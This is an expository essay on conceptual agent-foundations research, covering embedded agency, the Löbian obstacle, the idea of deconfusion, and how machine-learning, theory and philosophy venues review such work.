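# Conceptual agent-foundations research and the publishing standards of machine learning, theory and philosophy venues

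## What agent-foundations research is and what it produces

Agent foundations is conceptual and mathematical research on what agents are and how they can reason, make decisions and trust themselves. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a chess program or a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than either. The field began largely at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers feared that people would build very capable AI systems before anyone understood how to make them pursue the goals their makers intended, a problem known as AI alignment. MIRI's web page for its first research agenda describes the work as developing "the basic conceptual tools and theory" that engineers of such systems will probably need. Two typical questions are how a reasoner can model a world bigger than itself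 and how an agent can trust reasoning that it has not done yet.

### A reasoner smaller than its world

The standard theory of rational belief assumes that a reasoner can consider every way the world might be. A Bayesian reasoner gives each possibility a probability, then lowers the probability of those that fit its observations badly. *Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this assumption with Alexei, a video game player who sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in his head. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei. It is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, and none of the environments it considers contains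 AIXI itself.

Emmy, a character in *Embedded Agency*, lives inside the world she wants to change. A complete model of that world would have to include a complete model of Emmy, which alone would fill her head. So the true description of her world is not among the hypotheses she considers. This violates realizability, the statistical assumption that the reasoner's prior gives the truth a nonzero probability.

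Without realizability, Bayesian prediction still works better than one might expect. If a Bayesian agent such as Emmy gives a hypothesis h the prior probability π(h), then h can outscore her by at most log 1/π(h) in total, where the score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happened. A hypothesis with a prior of 1/1024 can therefore beat her by at most ten bits over any length of time, whether or not it is true. But Emmy's beliefs may swing between wrong hypotheses forever, her probabilities may not match frequencies, and she may misidentify causes. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that the optimality results for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, all needed realizability.

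More memory would not solve Emmy's problem, because her model is part of what she is modeling. Similarly, a cartographer cannot accurately map the final route of a road if the builders will look at the map and then choose a different route. One partial solution is the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can consult it, and answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false. This avoids the paradox, but agents that use the oracle need unlimited computing power, which Emmy lacked to begin with.

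### Trusting reasoning not yet done

MIRI's researchers use the term Vingean reflection for reasoning about a later self or successor without predicting its every action. For example, someone driving to a new city plans the route but not each turn of the wheel, and trusts a later self to handle the details. The term is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict beings smarter than oneself. An agent that could check in advance everything its successor would do would already be as smart as the successor.

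Formal logic makes the difficulty exact. Take an agent that acts only on what it can prove, and let it consider building a successor that will act on proofs in the same formal system. To approve the plan it needs to know, for every claim P the successor might act on, that if P has a proof then P is true. But by a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a sufficiently strong system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P itself. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that":

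□(□P → P) → □P

A system that proved the soundness of all its own proofs would prove every statement, including false ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff built their account of self-modifying AI around this "Löbian obstacle", and MIRI announced a draft in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) after two workshops had refined it. The problem arises even if the successor is no different, since, as *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) observes, a machine about to rewrite itself cannot affirm the soundness of its current reasoning. Trust without any reason does not solve the problem either, because an agent that simply assumes its later selves will do the right thing can put off a task forever, always expecting a later self to do it.

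It is less clear how far the obstacle extends beyond agents that reason by formal proof. The 2014 agenda reported that many of these obstacles carried over to early probabilistic logics. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They define trust without mentioning proof. One agent trusts another, or its own later self, when it would not prefer to modify the other given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, and aims instead for approximate trust over a limited horizon.

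### Origins and present size

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the original programme. It chose problems that seemed concrete enough to start on at once and that ordinary AI research might not solve in passing. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, on corrigibility (how to build an agent that accepts correction), decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection, realistic world-models and the learning of values. The label "agent foundations" dates from 2016, when MIRI retitled the overview to distinguish it from a second agenda. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant later regrouped most of the problems around Emmy, an example agent that is part of its own environment. Soares and Fallenstein had argued that safety required understanding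 these problems, whereas *Embedded Agency* presents a central mystery about how the world works and likens the field's relation to other alignment research to that of science to engineering.

MIRI has since turned mostly to public communication, according to *We are confused about agency*, an essay by a researcher in the field. Small groups continue the research. Dovetail, led by Alex Altair, averaged two full-time researchers over the year, according to his comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*. AIXI Labs will study idealized agents, according to the announcement on Matt Dellago's page at the web forum LessWrong. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a five-day conference of about 35 people in March 2026, the third in its series. *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* advertised a broader meeting on mathematical alignment research that August,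 for more than a hundred people. Because the field is so small, few people could referee its papers.

### Deconfusion

In MIRI's 2018 research update, Nate Soares named the field's aim "deconfusion", which he defined as making people able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". The update also announced that MIRI would keep most new results private by default. Demski (2021) adopts Soares's definition in *Deconfusion*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, and notes that it applies to any subject.

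Soares's example is infinity. At ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides would give 8 = 0. By his account, the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Georg Cantor's work cleared the matter up in the late nineteenth century. The decisive step was to define two collections as the same size if one can pair off their members with none left over. For example, one can add eight new objects to the counting numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, then pair the new objects with the numbers 0 to 7 and each old number n with n + 8. Nothing is left over, so the enlarged collection is the same size as the original, which is what "8 plus infinity is infinity" means under this definition.

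"Infinity minus infinity" has no single value, so the step to 8 = 0 is invalid. Removing all the counting numbers leaves nothing, removing all except the first eight leaves eight, and removing the even ones leaves infinitely many, even though the collection removed has the same infinite size each time. Cantor's definition also made it possible to ask questions that nobody in 1700 could have asked properly, such as whether all infinities are the same size. He showed that they are not by proving that no pairing matches the counting numbers with the points on a line.

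At twenty, Soares could think clearly about infinity without being a better mathematician than the people of 1700, because he had learned the concepts from others. That is much of the appeal of deconfusion, but deconfusion work is also hard to get credit for, because the answer tends to sound obvious once stated. Soares gives this as one reason he found no AI venue that would take such results.

Chess is an example closer to AI. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon showed how a machine could in principle, by describing ideal play as a search through a tree of moves and replies. No one can search the whole tree, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical chess heuristic without knowing the ideal procedure it approximates.

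Adam Shimi (2021), in the discussion of *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion*, excludes proposed solutions to the alignment problem from deconfusion because they are mostly problem solving. Dovetail's page *Deconfusion* ties the term to a field whose researchers feel sure that certain objects should be definable but have not managed to define them. *We are confused about agency* questions that description. It argues that economics, statistics, game theory and learning theory already share powerful concepts for agency, and that agency may be like biological life, intricate and varied without being confusing. Its author puts the probability that "confused" is simply the wrong word at about 65%. A commenter replies that the anomalies in current expected utility theory point to a better theory that has yet to be found. Neither side can show whether a clean theory of limited agents exists, and the value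 of much of the field depends on whether one does.

### What comes out of the work

The most modest product is a definition. A comment under Shimi's *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* suggests triangulating a definition from at least three separate uses of the concept. The definition of trust in *Understanding Trust* does well by this standard because it covers an AI system preserving its own safeguards, people relying on an AI system, and an AI system leaving people free to correct it.

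A problem statement is good if a reader could recognize a solution. MIRI's shutdown problem meets this standard. The task is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, and that give it no incentive to cause or prevent the press. The agenda also states corrigibility more generally, as the question of what sort of reasoning reflects the fact that an agent is incomplete and potentially flawed. That statement doesn't meet the standard, because almost anything might count as an answer.

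The field's most prominent products are thought experiments, such as the five-and-ten problem. An agent that wants money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. The trouble comes from the sentence "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". If this sentence were provable, the agent would find the proof and take the 5. The first half would then be true because the agent gets 5, and the second half would be true because in logic a conditional with a false "if" part is true. The agent can follow this reasoning too, so it can prove that the sentence is true if provable. By Löb's theorem the sentence is then provable, and an agent that searches long enough takes the $5. A good thought experiment shows that one assumption causes the failure, here the treatment of "what if I did otherwise" as ordinary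 logical implication, and does not depend on an incidental detail. Demski and Garrabrant concede that their agent's tie-breaking rule affects the result, and go on to examine an agent without that rule.

An impossibility result has little value unless it rules out something people rely on. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own reasoning. It argues that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are built on one of these logics, and it offers two replacements.

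The most ambitious product is a formal framework, such as logical induction, MIRI's method for giving probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. At a minimum, the objects a framework defines must exist, and self-reference can easily make them impossible. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes predictors whose possible worlds contain agents using the same predictor, and proves that such predictors exist. A further test is whether the framework can be used to answer any question it was not built to answer.

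### Neither mathematics nor experiment

Much of this work looks like mathematics, but the difficulty of a proof is a poor guide to the worth of the result. *Understanding Trust* proves that an agent which chooses its whole policy in advance never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself, as long as the payoff depends only on the agent's outward behavior. The proof takes a few lines. Every self-modifying policy has a counterpart with the same outward behavior and no self-modification, so the two score the same. Demski and colleagues call the result "not very satisfying" because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust anyone, not because the proof is easy. Their next theorem lets the agent decide case by case, but it rests on what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

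Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* argues that the field differs from both mathematics and science. A mathematician may pick any axioms, whether or not they describe anything, but Altair wants to understand a real phenomenon. For him, a theorem about the wrong objects is a failure even if its proof is valid, and finding the right objects is most of the job. Experiments do not help him either, because the powerful agents he cares about do not exist yet, and he thinks he needs a better understanding of what people already know, not more data. He writes that being asked for an experiment feels like being asked why he hasn't soldered up a prototype. His model is Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936 without running tests.

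One commenter on the essay objects to the comparison, arguing that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that formalizes neatly, and that people remember it because it worked. The commenter adds that humans and current AI models are both available as partly agent-like test cases, and that there is little reason to trust a theory that explains neither of them about anything else. Another commenter replies that thought experiments and pure reasoning have produced a large share of science's basic concepts, from Galileo's relativity to information theory. This is a fair defense of starting without experiments, but a weaker defense of never checking the results. Not everyone in the field shares Altair's view. In 2018, Soares described new MIRI projects that would build software to test the researchers' intuitions.

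### Forums and peer review

These arguments took place, as is typical, in public comment threads. Much agent-foundations research first appeared on the Alignment Forum, a moderated website without formal peer review where approved members post and anyone can read the replies. People who follow the field treat the posts as literature. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* went through every Alignment Forum post of the year along with the alignment preprints, and the bibliography of *Embedded Agency* lists blog posts alongside journal articles.

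An author sends a manuscript to an academic journal or conference, and an editor or programme chair passes it to a few specialist reviewers, who are usually anonymous and unpaid. They report on whether the work is correct, new and important enough for that venue, and the editor accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. An editor can also reject a manuscript without review, which is called desk rejection, usually because the paper seems outside the venue's scope or clearly below its standard. Journals take submissions all year and may put a paper through several rounds of revision. Conferences set a deadline, typically allow authors one short reply to the reviewers, and announce every decision on the same day. In computer science, unlike philosophy, conference papers count for as much as journal articles or more. A venue is archival if the version it publishes is the permanent version of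 record, which the author may not publish again elsewhere. Many workshops are non-archival, so an author can present a paper there and still send it to a journal.

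## The argument that deconfusion has no academic venue

The claim that deconfusion has nowhere to publish appears most plainly in a footnote to Nate Soares's discussion of logical induction in MIRI's 2018 research update. Soares wrote that the logical induction paper excited him because he and his colleagues could now write down a theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, even in principle, which they could not do a few years earlier. This mattered to him more than any particular algorithm or theorem. In the footnote, he said there "appears to be no venue in AI" for the report that "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y", partly because Y sounds too obvious to impress once stated. He also apologized for his own academic papers, which he thought did a poor job of saying what had confused him and how the result showed that he was less confused.

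Soares had made a similar point two years earlier. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), he called MIRI's problems "an awkward fit for academia" and gave this as part of the reason for having a nonprofit work on them. The organizers of the Iliad conferences later said much the same.

### The footnote as an argument

Spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

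1. The value of deconfusion work is that people end up less confused.
2. Reviewers recognize a contribution by some other sign: a better score at a machine-learning conference, a hard theorem at a theory conference, a move in an existing debate at a philosophy journal.
3. Rewriting the work to show one of these signs hides its value or loses it.
4. So the work has no natural academic home.

Soares's claim is narrower than this. He spoke only of AI venues, and he said there were "a bunch of reasons" for the gap. Mathematicians and philosophers regularly publish definitions and distinctions, so the argument needs to be tested separately for theory and philosophy venues.

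The conclusion also doesn't quite follow. A paper can both clear up a confusion and prove a hard theorem, so reviewers may accept it for the theorem while readers still get the clarification. Hiding a paper's value is also much less serious than losing it, because an author can reveal what is hidden with a better introduction or an accompanying blog post. Soares's apology is about hiding value, so it may partly be a complaint about his own exposition.

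In 2016 Soares said that MIRI deliberately looked for questions that did not suit the established methods of computer science, because it expected to add more there. He hoped that some deep problems would turn out to be ill-suited to the usual tools but not especially hard. If MIRI picked its problems partly for their poor fit, that poor fit is weak evidence about deconfusion in general.

### Three senses of "home"

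"Home" can mean at least three things. The first is acceptance, where some venue publishes the work. The second is competent review, where the venue has referees who can tell good work of this kind from bad. The third and most demanding is credit for the right thing, where referees and readers value the work for what its authors think is valuable in it. If a paper is accepted because of a theorem that its authors regard as mere support for the main idea, the theorem may have been competently reviewed, but the paper has not received credit for the right thing.

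Different evidence would count against each premise depending on which sense is at stake.

| Premise | Evidence against it: acceptance | Evidence against it: competent review | Evidence against it: credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value is reduced confusion | Researchers use the published papers mainly for their theorems or algorithms | Experts on the problem say they were not confused before, or are no less confused afterwards | The authors, or people who build on the work, name a theorem as the main achievement |
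| Reviewers go by another sign | A venue regularly publishes papers whose main product is a definition or distinction | Referees ask whether a definition is the right one and can argue for an answer | Referees, prize committees or later papers praise the clarification itself |
| Rewriting hides or loses the value | Authors publish papers that still say openly what used to be confusing | Referees of the rewritten paper can state the original problem and judge how far the result solves it | Readers take the new concept away from the rewritten paper, as well as the theorem |

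The argument claims only that no venue regularly accepts deconfusion work, so a single accepted paper doesn't refute it. A single rejection shows even less, since selective venues reject most submissions. Referees' reports are better evidence than either, because referees give reasons. Most reports are private, but one set on MIRI's papers is public.

### The 2016 reviews of MIRI's papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that was considering a grant to MIRI, had eight outside experts and four of its own technical advisers review MIRI's recent work anonymously. MIRI had sent it five results that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy published the reports on three papers as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The outside experts answered much the same questions as a referee would, about novelty, technical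 quality, significance and clarity, although they weren't deciding on publication. They also had to say how hard it would be for someone else to derive the results, and one of the sample answers was about a month of a graduate student's time.

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* is about making predictions when the correct answers take longer and longer to arrive, as they do when a computer works through ever longer calculations. One expert reviewer wrote that any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". Another estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a formally correct argument, which this reviewer thought the paper lacked.

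Soares agreed that the result was easy, but found it interesting because of how it related to a companion paper, *Inductive Coherence*. The method in the delays paper learns statistical patterns, so after seeing enough digits of π, a reasoner should be as confident that some distant digit is 5 as that it is 3. The companion paper's method enforces logical constraints, so claims known to exclude each other get probabilities that add up to at most 1. A good reasoner would do both. MIRI was surprised that the simple brute-force methods for the two tasks did not work together, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction.

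A referee with only one of the two papers could easily miss this. An Open Philanthropy adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* did notice it, but cited MIRI's blog post for its importance. So the paper's value was hard to see from the paper alone, as the argument predicts. But seeing that value did not change the adviser's verdict much. The adviser thought the clash between the two notions of good reasoning was perhaps the more interesting part, and was "still not super optimistic".

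The delays paper is also the best evidence that rewriting can lose value. The reviewer who found fault with the proofs thought the paper should have used the existing framework for learning from delayed feedback. Soares had predicted this complaint. He replied that most of the usual simplifications would break the link between the textbook problem and the one MIRI cared about, which was to predict the outputs of all computations from the order in which they finish. But some of the poor reception was what any paper with a shaky proof would get. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax" and that the notation was stranger than it had to be, because "we aren't natives to this subfield". A colleague posted clarifications.

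The reports on *Inductive Coherence* fit the argument less well. One outside expert left the question about difficulty blank and asked why the properties in the paper's definition were the "right" ones. The definition constrains the probabilities that a reasoner gives to a sequence of statements in which each implies the next, and the expert saw no reason why anyone making real decisions should care about such sequences. Another expert wanted natural examples in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older methods did not, and Soares accepted that the lack of them was a weakness. These are the questions one should ask about a definition, so the experts were judging the paper as conceptual work, at least in part, and they were not impressed.

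*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, did best. HOL (higher-order logic) is a formal system that software can use to check proofs. The paper implements a way for such a system to reason about its own proofs through any chosen number of layers, though each layer requires a stronger mathematical assumption. This is one approach to the Löbian obstacle. The paper already had an academic venue, in the sense that a specialist conference on interactive theorem proving had accepted it and published it in 2015.

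Soares, writing from memory, told Open Philanthropy that the paper "strips out the AI motivation entirely", and gave a 10% chance that an outside reviewer would rate it good. The outside reviewer called the results "an important milestone" and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. The reviewer also correctly described the motivating case, a program that would install a new version of itself only after checking that the new version is reasonable. But one of the internal advisers found only "brief allusions" to AI safety. The rewriting had kept the technical problem, which was enough for a reader from the neighboring field, but had hidden most of the reason for caring about it.

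### Definitions that look obvious afterwards

Obviousness is a harder problem, because better exposition makes it worse. In an email that Soares appended to his comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expected the techniques that would eventually matter to have simple cores, about three paragraphs long, to which any reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would respond, "Oh I could have thought of that." He thought hard-looking proofs mostly marked the places where MIRI was still flailing around. If he is right, a referee who rewards difficulty will reward MIRI's least valuable work. But people also say "I could have thought of that" about trivial remarks, and they are usually right.

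Category theory, now a standard language of modern mathematics, began with definitions of this sort. Mathematicians called some constructions "natural" without a general definition of the word. *General Theory of Natural Equivalences* (Eilenberg and Mac Lane, 1945) opened with the example of a vector space and its dual. A vector space is a collection of things one can add and scale, such as arrows drawn from a point. Its dual is the collection of linear functions that turn those arrows into numbers.

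In finite dimensions, one can match each vector with a function in the dual, but only after an arbitrary choice of units. For vectors along a line, if u is the unit, the usual recipe matches u with the function that gives u the value 1, and so matches 2u with the function that gives u the value 2. If 2u is the unit instead, the same recipe matches 2u with the function that gives 2u the value 1, and therefore gives u the value ½. The function matched with 2u thus depends on the unit. Matching a vector v with a member of the dual of the dual requires no such choice, because v is matched with the rule "take any function in the dual and apply it to v".

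To say what makes the second matching natural, Eilenberg and Mac Lane needed three definitions. A category consists of objects and mappings between them. Mappings combine in sequence, the grouping makes no difference, and each object has an identity mapping that changes nothing. A functor F turns every object X of one category into an object F(X) of another, and every mapping f from X to Y into a mapping F(f) from F(X) to F(Y), and it preserves identities and sequences. A natural transformation τ between functors F and G gives each object X a mapping τ_X from F(X) to G(X), such that for every f from X to Y:

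G(f) ∘ τ_X = τ_Y ∘ F(f)

Matching first and then moving along f gives the same result as moving first and then matching. The double dual satisfies this condition because both routes send v to the rule that takes a function ψ on Y to the number ψ(f(v)).

The definitions of category theory are not difficult once written down. Marquis (2006), in *What is Category Theory?*, traces the theory to a puzzle. Samuel Eilenberg, a topologist, noticed that one of Saunders Mac Lane's calculations in algebra gave exactly the same answer as a known calculation about a topological space. Explaining the coincidence properly required showing that certain mappings fit together for every continuous map, so the definitions served a specific purpose from the start.

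The *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* published the paper, which ran to 64 pages. Roberts (2019), in *"First" use of 'Category theory' to describe our field*, reproduces a later recollection in which Mac Lane called the paper "far out" and said that it "might not have seen the light of day". Eilenberg helped its chances because he knew the editor and could suggest a referee with a taste for abstract ideas. Eilenberg had said that the subject would never need another paper. Even after publication, by Marquis's account, the new notions served for about fifteen years mainly as a helpful language, and the theory proper began only after two discoveries in 1955 and 1956.

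One of those discoveries, adjoint functors, is the best evidence I know of in this story that hindsight misleads.

The idea generalizes the familiar fact that a function of two inputs amounts to a function of the first input that returns a function of the second. Eilenberg and Mac Lane had known one version of this since 1942 and listed others in 1945. They had also just invented the vocabulary needed to define the general concept, yet they missed it, and Mac Lane often wondered why. A reader's sense that they could have thought of an idea is therefore weak evidence that anyone would have.

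Later work by mathematicians showed that the 1945 definitions of category theory mattered, and no referee in 1945 could have checked that. A referee of a deconfusion paper is in the same position. Easy definitions that led nowhere are mostly forgotten, so the success of category theory is weak evidence about the odds for any new one.

Eilenberg, as a journal editor, also didn't want to hear how an author had stopped being confused. In *Some Recollections About Sammy Eilenberg*, Sontag remembers giving him a paper on noncommutative rings and being told the next day that it was rubbish. Sontag's thesis advisor had taught him to begin with intuition and motivation and lead the reader to the results. Eilenberg told him, "Just tell me what the theorem is", helped him rewrite the paper that way, and accepted it. Sontag does not suggest that the paper lost anything in the rewrite, and a paper whose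 value lies in its theorem probably wouldn't lose much. A deconfusion paper edited the same way would lose the part that Soares apologized for leaving out.

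## What machine-learning conferences count as a contribution

Soares's footnote was about AI venues, and the main ones are the annual conferences NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The first NeurIPS, held in Denver in 1987, drew around 600 scientists and produced 90 papers. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, count 7,896 papers in this year's NeurIPS main track, compared with 6,352 at ICML and 5,355 at ICLR. No editor could know all the fields involved, so each conference gives thousands of reviewers the same set of questions.

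### The written criteria

None of the three conferences requires state-of-the-art results. ICLR tells its 2026 reviewers that lacking them is not in itself a reason to reject a paper, and that a paper has value if it convincingly demonstrates "new, relevant, impactful knowledge", which may be theoretical. Its reviewers must say what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the results support the claims, and how significant the work is.

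ICML has reviewers rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, then give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6. Originality can come from a new perspective or from removing a restrictive assumption from an earlier theorem. Significance is harder to show for agent foundations, because ICML asks whether a paper advances "understanding, capabilities, or practice in machine learning". A result about agents that act on formal proofs may advance understanding of something other than machine learning.

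NeurIPS now lists separate types of contribution, unlike ICML's main-track form and ICLR's reviewer guide. Authors submitting to its 2026 main track had to label their paper General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility or Negative Results, and NeurIPS gave reviewers different instructions for each. As written, these instructions address much of Soares's complaint.

Papers of the Theory type need no experiments, and one way for them to be significant is to propose a "theoretically rigorous mathematical framework or definition". The stated reason is that "good abstractions provide the community with a new vocabulary", which is close to what people in agent foundations mean by deconfusion. The main contribution must still consist of analysis and proofs. Logical induction would easily fit this type, but an essay like *Embedded Agency* would not, because it mostly explains why a set of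 problems is hard.

The "concept" in Concept & Feasibility is apparently a concept for a method, although this paper type sounds like the natural place for such an essay. It is for highly novel ideas too big for one paper to validate, and authors can support them with "some combination of empirical, analytical, and conceptual arguments". But the guidelines also expect evaluations that indicate the idea's wider promise, and the two model papers that NeurIPS (2026) offers both introduce methods and test them. One presents capsule networks, a neural-network design tested on images of handwritten digits, and the other presents a way to do approximate Bayesian inference on large datasets.

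Negative Results is more promising. One of its model papers is *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, which has no experiments and a very short central argument. Suppose a program gives each person a probability of, say, committing another crime. One would like the scores to be calibrated within each group, so that of the people who get a score of 0.3, 30% do reoffend. One would also like the people who reoffend to have the same average score x in every group, and the people who don't to have the same average score y. If a share p of a group reoffends, calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so:

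px + (1 − p)y = p, and therefore y = p(1 − x + y)

If two groups have different values of p, the same x and y must satisfy the equation for both, which is possible only if 1 − x + y = 0 and y = 0. Then x = 1, so the program must predict perfectly. If prediction is imperfect and the groups reoffend at different rates, no scoring system can be fair in all these ways at once.

This proof is easy to follow, and many readers must have thought they could have come up with it. Its value lies in the choice of the right three conditions. So NeurIPS's chairs do recognize the kind of contribution that Soares said had no venue, at least when it concerns something their community already argues about. They also require a negative result to contradict a widely held belief, and they rule out results about "something few people would need or want". A typical reviewer has no beliefs about self-trusting theorem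 provers for the Löbian obstacle to contradict, and could decide that it fails both requirements.

A paper whose main product is a definition may end up somewhere unexpected. *Fairness Through Awareness*, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, defines a fair classifier as one that treats similar people similarly. If M(a) gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person a, then for any two people a and b:

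D(M(a), M(b)) ≤ d(a, b)

Here d measures how different the two people are for the task, and D measures how differently they are treated. Because such a paper's main contribution is a new fairness metric, NeurIPS advises that it belongs in the Evaluations & Datasets track, which has its own review form. That track suits fairness, which can be measured in an existing system. It's less clear how well it would suit a definition of trust between an agent and its successor. Both fairness papers appeared at a theory conference, Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science, rather than at NeurIPS.

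### Instructions and scores

NeurIPS uses the new instructions with an older scoring scale. In the 2026 handbook, all five types share one review form. The top overall score is for papers with "exceptionally strong evaluation, reproducibility, and resources", and the only example of a reason to mark a paper as borderline is "limited evaluation". The guidelines tell reviewers to interpret the criteria by type, and a reviewer can read "evaluation" for a theory paper as the quality of its proofs, but a tired reviewer may not do so.

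The handbook warns area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions, that "unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't", and asks them to counter the bias. It also says that new approaches can't match the best existing results at first and that not all papers need extensive computation.

ICLR's two sample reviews give a better idea of what reviewers do in practice. Both assess papers on algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The favorable reviewer questions whether two theorems are new, checks a step in a proof and asks for more experiments. The unfavorable reviewer complains that no experiment clearly shows that the problem exists, and asks eleven questions about experimental details. These reviews are sensible for those papers, but a reviewer who learned the job from them would naturally ask for an experiment showing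 that the problem is real when reviewing an agent-foundations paper. Altair's complaint about soldering up a prototype was about that request.

A NeurIPS submission is limited to nine pages of main text, and reviewers don't have to read the appendices. An author who wants to explain what used to be confusing has to fit the explanation into the same nine pages as the results, and will probably cut the explanation if space runs short.

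### Why a score suits mass reviewing

A benchmark is a shared task and dataset with a score. In image classification, for example, researchers train their programs on the same labeled photographs and report how many photographs from a separate test set the programs label correctly. If the best earlier program got 78% and a new one gets 80%, a reviewer who has never worked on images can see what improved and by how much. The reviewer can also check fairly easily whether the researchers used the standard test set and tuned the competing methods as carefully as their own. An area chair can compare two such papers without understanding either in depth.

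*Understanding Trust* defines one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second. To evaluate this definition, a reviewer has to know the rival definitions, think of cases where the definitions give different verdicts, and decide which verdicts are right. Someone from outside the subfield may need a week to do this, and two good reviewers may still disagree afterwards.

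Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) that benchmarks have also done more for machine learning than save reviewers time. Researchers can do whatever they like with the training data, and their models are then ranked on data set aside for testing. By textbook statistics, this method should have failed long ago, because thousands of researchers reused the same test sets and could have tuned their models to the quirks of those sets. To check, Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, the most influential image benchmark (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Hardt considers the rankings from benchmarks more reliable than the scores.

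A benchmark can get an outsider with an unpopular idea a fair hearing that a panel of experts might have refused. In 2012 many computer-vision researchers doubted that neural networks were worth the trouble. Then a network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up, and nobody had to be persuaded by argument. But the outsider needs a system that runs. Much of agent foundations concerns agents that nobody can build yet or that would need unlimited computing power, so this work can't win acceptance through a benchmark.

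Hardt also writes that large language models have weakened the recipe. Developers train them on different and often undisclosed data, so a higher score may only mean more training on similar tasks. This makes scores harder to compare, but it doesn't reduce the work of judging a definition.

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Birhane, Kalluri, Card and colleagues, is the best-known study of what the field values. They read 100 highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019, and recorded, line by line, each feature presented as a merit. They found 59 such values. The most common were performance, generalization, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a societal need, and 1% discussed possible harms.

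The study supports the premise that machine-learning authors usually promote their papers for something other than reducing confusion. It is weaker evidence about reviewers, because citations reflect what other researchers found useful and a sample of published papers excludes those that reviewers rejected. Authors may also emphasize performance out of habit, even in papers that people cite for their ideas. The newest papers in the sample are seven years old, so they predate NeurIPS's contribution types.

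### How much a rejection shows

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its acceptance decisions depend on luck. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. In a later analysis, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence attributed about half the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective opinion. The scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers that came out elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. They concluded that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

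The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin, Liang and colleagues report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) that the committees disagreed on 23% of them, and that about half of the accepted papers would again have changed if the conference had rerun the process.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a rejection reveals about a paper's chances elsewhere. Suppose two committees review the same 1,000 papers, each accepts 230, and they disagree on 230. Then both accept 115, each accepts another 115 that the other rejects, and both reject 655. Committees that picked at random would disagree on about 354, so reviewing is a good deal more consistent than random selection. Of the 770 papers that the first committee rejects, the second accepts 115, or 15%. A rejection by one committee therefore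 lowers a paper's estimated chance of acceptance by the other from 23% to 15%, while an acceptance raises it to 50%.

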